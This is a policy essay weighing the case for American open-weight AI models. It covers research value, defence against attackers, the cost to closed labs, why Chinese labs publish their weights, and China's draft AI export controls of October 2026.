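A country has real control over what goes into a model only if it pretrains the model at home, and it gives up some of that control by publishing the weights. Anyone abroad can retrain an American model to express other values, as Perplexity did with a Chinese one. If the US wants foreigners to use a model with American values, it has to rely on most of them keeping the defaults, which they probably will.

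### Research at home

The Action Plan calls open models essential for academic research, which often needs both the weights and the training data. Nathan Lambert, who in 2023 joined Ai2, the institute behind the fully open Olmo models, argues on Interconnects that this benefit has the greatest long-term impact because it determines how fast the research community can make progress.

A reasoning model is much less useful for this purpose without its base model. Most of what researchers know about whether reasoning training adds ability comes from comparing models before and after that training, and nobody outside OpenAI can do this for gpt-oss. A model's country of origin matters less. Much of this research used Alibaba's Qwen models, and the results would have been no more useful if the models had been American.

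A domestic model helps researchers most when its developer also publishes material that foreign developers keep private, such as the training data and checkpoints from each stage. Olmo 3 and K2-Horizon did more for research in this respect than a stronger model released only as finished weights.

### Defence against attackers

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 prompted the largest public campaign for open weights so far, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). On 24 July 2026, an open letter led by Microsoft, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), asked the US government not to restrict open models. The letter concedes that nobody can recall published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace, but argues that attackers already use advanced AI, so "defenders need access to models with comparable capabilities".

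Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories, including OpenAI, which signed later than most. Many would profit from widespread use of open models. Nvidia and AMD sell the chips that run them, and Microsoft and Amazon rent out computers. DoorDash, which also signed, was one of three companies that the House committees questioned about American firms' use of Chinese models.

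Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in the company's reply that open models without dangerous capabilities are "a public good" and that Anthropic had never advocated a ban. He rejected the claim that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and thought it at least as likely to help attackers more. In biology, a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while protecting the population would take years even in the best case.

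Amodei wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, to settle such questions. He doesn't specify in the statement whether a base model should be tested as it stands or after conversion.

Anthropic sells access to closed models, so restrictions on open ones could help its business. One critic, quoted by The Next Web, wrote that open weights compete "with their corporate economic strategy". Mishcon de Reya, a law firm, points out that Anthropic also sells to US government and defence customers. The firm thinks Anthropic objects to powerful AI in the wrong state's hands, and that this may be sound American policy but isn't a safety argument. Anthropic does have these interests, but Amodei could still be right about viruses.

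The evidence on hacking is mixed. R Street reports that two security firms, Vidoc and Aisle, got results comparable to those of Anthropic's restricted Mythos model by having several older open models search the same code. Searching code is presumably easier once someone has announced that it contains serious flaws. Attackers benefit too. The House committees cite public reports that someone used a Chinese open-source hacking tool and a DeepSeek model to breach several of South Korea's largest banks in late September and early October 2026.

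A raw base model would be almost no use to most defenders. A small company that wants to check its software needs an agent that already works, and it has less time and expertise to make one than a determined attacker. Several finished foreign models are available and would meet this need. A finished American model adds most for organisations that can't or won't use Chinese ones, such as government agencies. Some of these can get closed models through schemes like Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gives vetted organisations early access to the company's hacking models. Others are too small for Glasswing, and nobody seems to have measured how many there are.

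### What it costs the closed developers

Rivals can also download an American open model and use it to turn their own base models into reasoning models. They gain little if the model is weaker than the best Chinese ones. The more serious harm may be to the American companies that pay for the most advanced closed models.

Francis (2026) makes this argument in Palladium, a political magazine. Research and training can account for over half of a major lab's computing costs, and serving customers accounts for the rest. A company that hosts somebody else's open model pays only for the serving. If research and training make up half the costs, the host can charge half as much and still break even. Francis fears that American labs will lose the income that pays for their next models, which the US military increasingly needs. He runs a company that sells AI to the police, so he isn't writing as a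 competitor of the big labs. But he is a former colleague of Dean Ball of OpenAI, and he discusses Ball's suggestion of a "soft ban", in which regulatory pressure and uncertainty would keep large American companies away from foreign open models. OpenAI itself signed the letter against restrictions.

Francis prefers subsidies for the closed labs, but admits the problem may never arise because investors value some of these labs at close to a trillion dollars. The letter's signatories see the same price pressure as an advantage because it lowers costs for everyone who uses AI.

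His argument is about Chinese models, but it applies at least as strongly to a good American one. Lambert noted in 2025 that startups were the main users of Qwen and that larger companies were more hesitant to adopt Chinese models. Those larger companies are probably among the best customers of OpenAI and Anthropic, and an American open model as good as Kimi could win them over where Kimi could not. The open model that would most increase American influence might therefore also do the most damage to American frontier companies.

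### What withholding a model denies to others

If American developers had published no open models in 2026, anyone could still have downloaded Kimi K3.1 Pro on 3 December. It was well ahead of Amazon's Ergo, the strongest American open model, so withholding Ergo would have denied a rival state or a criminal almost nothing. Publishing only a base version of Ergo would have denied them just as little and made the model useless to most Americans who might have wanted it.

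If a model is stronger than every open rival, however, publishing only its base would delay a capable state by perhaps a few months. It would delay most criminal groups and small companies until somebody turned the base into a good reasoning model and posted it. Withholding both the base and the reasoning model would delay everyone until an open rival caught up, which takes about three months by Raschka's figures.

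Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, estimates that open models trail closed ones by about six months and expects the gap to last. He thinks that if closed models are safe and open ones are not, the closed models would have those months to warn people and prepare. The House committees are less comfortable because GLM-5.3 so quickly matched the hacking skill of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release.

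Alexander also assumes that people can use an open model but can't improve on it. That is true if improving means overtaking the frontier labs, which no outsider has done. But Cursor's work on Kimi K2.5 shows that a well-funded company can make an open model much better in a single field.

Zvi was more pessimistic in January 2025. He called any strategy "fragile" if it depends on a lasting American lead or on closed models staying ahead of open ones. Withholding a leading model can still be worthwhile, because defenders can fix a lot of software in a few months. But if they don't, the country has given up the benefits of publishing and gained very little.

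### Why Chinese developers publish

*Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) describes several good commercial reasons for DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai to publish their weights. An open release attracts investors and talented staff, as DeepSeek's did. Businesses that use Qwen might buy more of Alibaba's cloud services. US export controls limit China's supply of chips, so its startups struggle to serve many customers while training their next models. Publishing the weights lets other people supply the hardware to run the current ones.

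The government benefits too, since people who build on Chinese technology may come to think better of China, and cheap open models put pressure on expensive American ones. Observers disagree about how much of this Beijing planned. Zvi doubted in January 2025 that R1's release was part of a Communist Party strategy and thought the Party was "asleep at the wheel". The House committees concluded in November 2026 that open releases are now a deliberate state strategy to make other countries dependent. They cite a State Council instruction to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and state funds and subsidised computing for developers that are losing money.

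Both accounts could be right, because officials may have adopted the strategy after seeing how well R1 did. The committees support their case by comparing Chinese AI with Huawei's network equipment, which Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to remove. In China's state-run Global Times, *How the US seeks to sideline Chinese open-source AI* (Gao and Huang, 2026) accuses Washington of using fear and doubt to turn the world against Chinese models.

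### Whether open publication will last

Open models are expensive to train, and *Open Weight Durability* argues that no company that publishes them earns back the cost. Developers publish because they are behind and want attention. Meta promoted open weights when it trailed its rivals and stopped when it seemed to be ahead. The essay predicts that a Chinese lab would also stop if its models beat Claude and GPT. The House committees already see signs of a change in new licences that require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.

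If this is right, the open models that would add most to what people can already do are the least likely to be released. A country that wants a steady supply needs developers with another source of income. The essay suggests Nvidia, which sells more chips when people run their own models. The same reasoning applies to cloud companies such as Amazon, and to universities and institutes with public or charitable funding.

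Governments may end open publication sooner. Alexander calls himself neutral on open weights. He values them because they let people own their AI, as "free yeomen" and not "corporate serfs", but doesn't expect them to last. He argues against using political capital on a ban now, because people dislike preparing for disasters but react strongly after a small one. He expects the first serious AI-assisted crime wave to lead governments to ban open models without activists' help. A later ban wouldn't remove weights already on people's hard drives, so his approach depends on the first disaster being small. Alexander acknowledges that it may not be if it involves biological weapons, where attempts are rare and AI is improving quickly.

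Webster sees cyberattacks on Chinese targets as a plausible reason for Beijing to act. He thinks dissidents using the models are a less likely reason, because China already monitors its internet closely and the best models can need millions of dollars in hardware to run at full capacity. In July 2026 Xi Jinping called for encouraging "open source and openness", which some people took as a promise that the releases would continue, but he asked for security and controllability in the same speech. Webster thinks the government hadn't yet decided how to balance the two.

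### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026, Beijing proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (Rong, 2026), an article in a Chinese current-affairs magazine, a large model's core technology would need an export licence if the model took at least 10²⁶ operations to train, has at least two trillion parameters, or ranks among the ten most capable in the world. The draft would also ban some exports, including models trained on the state's most sensitive data and AI that generates malicious code.

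China's AI export controls exempt technology already made public through open-source releases or academic papers, and AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that open-source exports would get simplified licensing. The controls also don't apply to foreigners who use Chinese models through websites, apps or paid online access.

| Model | Parameters | Condition it meets | Weights public? | Effect of the draft |
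| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi K3 | Over 2 trillion | Size | Yes | Exempt |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Over 2 trillion | Size | Yes | Open version exempt |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | Top-ten ranking | Yes | Exempt |
| ERNIE 5.0 (Baidu) | Over 2 trillion | Size | No | Restricted |

The exemption covers models that are already public, so it doesn't settle whether the next one can be released. The promise of simplified licensing suggests a developer would need permission before publishing the weights of a model that meets one of the conditions. Officials could then approve every request quickly or quietly hold some back. Reuters reported in July that officials had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting overseas access to the most advanced models.

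The conditions would also treat base and reasoning models unevenly. Reasoning training doesn't change a model's number of parameters, so the size limit applies to both versions or to neither. The ranking condition would mostly affect the finished model, because a raw base scores badly on the usual tests. The computing limit is high, about thirteen times the earlier estimate for pretraining MiMo-V2.6-Pro. A company with a new model of 1.6 trillion parameters might therefore be free to publish the base but need a licence for the reasoning version, even though others could turn the base into a reasoning model.

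Public consultation on the draft closed on 15 November, and the final rules are still pending. Exporters have had to register certain technology transfers since the day Beijing published the draft. Open releases have continued so far. Moonshot AI published Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, and that model is presumably also above the size limit because it shares K3's pretraining.

### What Washington has done

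By mid-October 2026 the United States had not responded to the copying of American models by banning Chinese open models or adding their developers to its trade blacklist, the Entity List, although Z.ai was already on it. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes a narrower approach that combines limits on what government agencies may buy, technical defences against copying, and support for American open models. Pressure seems to have grown soon afterwards. *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (Beijing Review, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry publicly opposed the sanctions on 21 October.

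Supporters of restrictions mostly want to limit where Americans use Chinese models. Just Security's article on DeepSeek proposed keeping these models out of critical systems. Amodei thinks even a ban on business use would be pointless for safety, because criminals are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He would restrict China's access to chips instead. A later Just Security essay argues that chip controls may gain time but can no longer determine who leads in AI. Brookings calls policies that impede American open models the greatest single potential threat to the country's lead.

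The first recommendation in the House committees' report of 20 November is to "Build the American Alternative", and the next is to find out which models American organisations are running. The committees found that the US has no open-weight model that competes on price and performance.

To fill that gap, an American developer would have to build a model that matches Kimi K3.1 Pro. That model would probably match Kimi's hacking skill too, since Moonshot AI's filtering removed little of that skill. An American alternative that people choose would therefore probably be dangerous by Amodei's standard, although it would add little to what attackers can already download.
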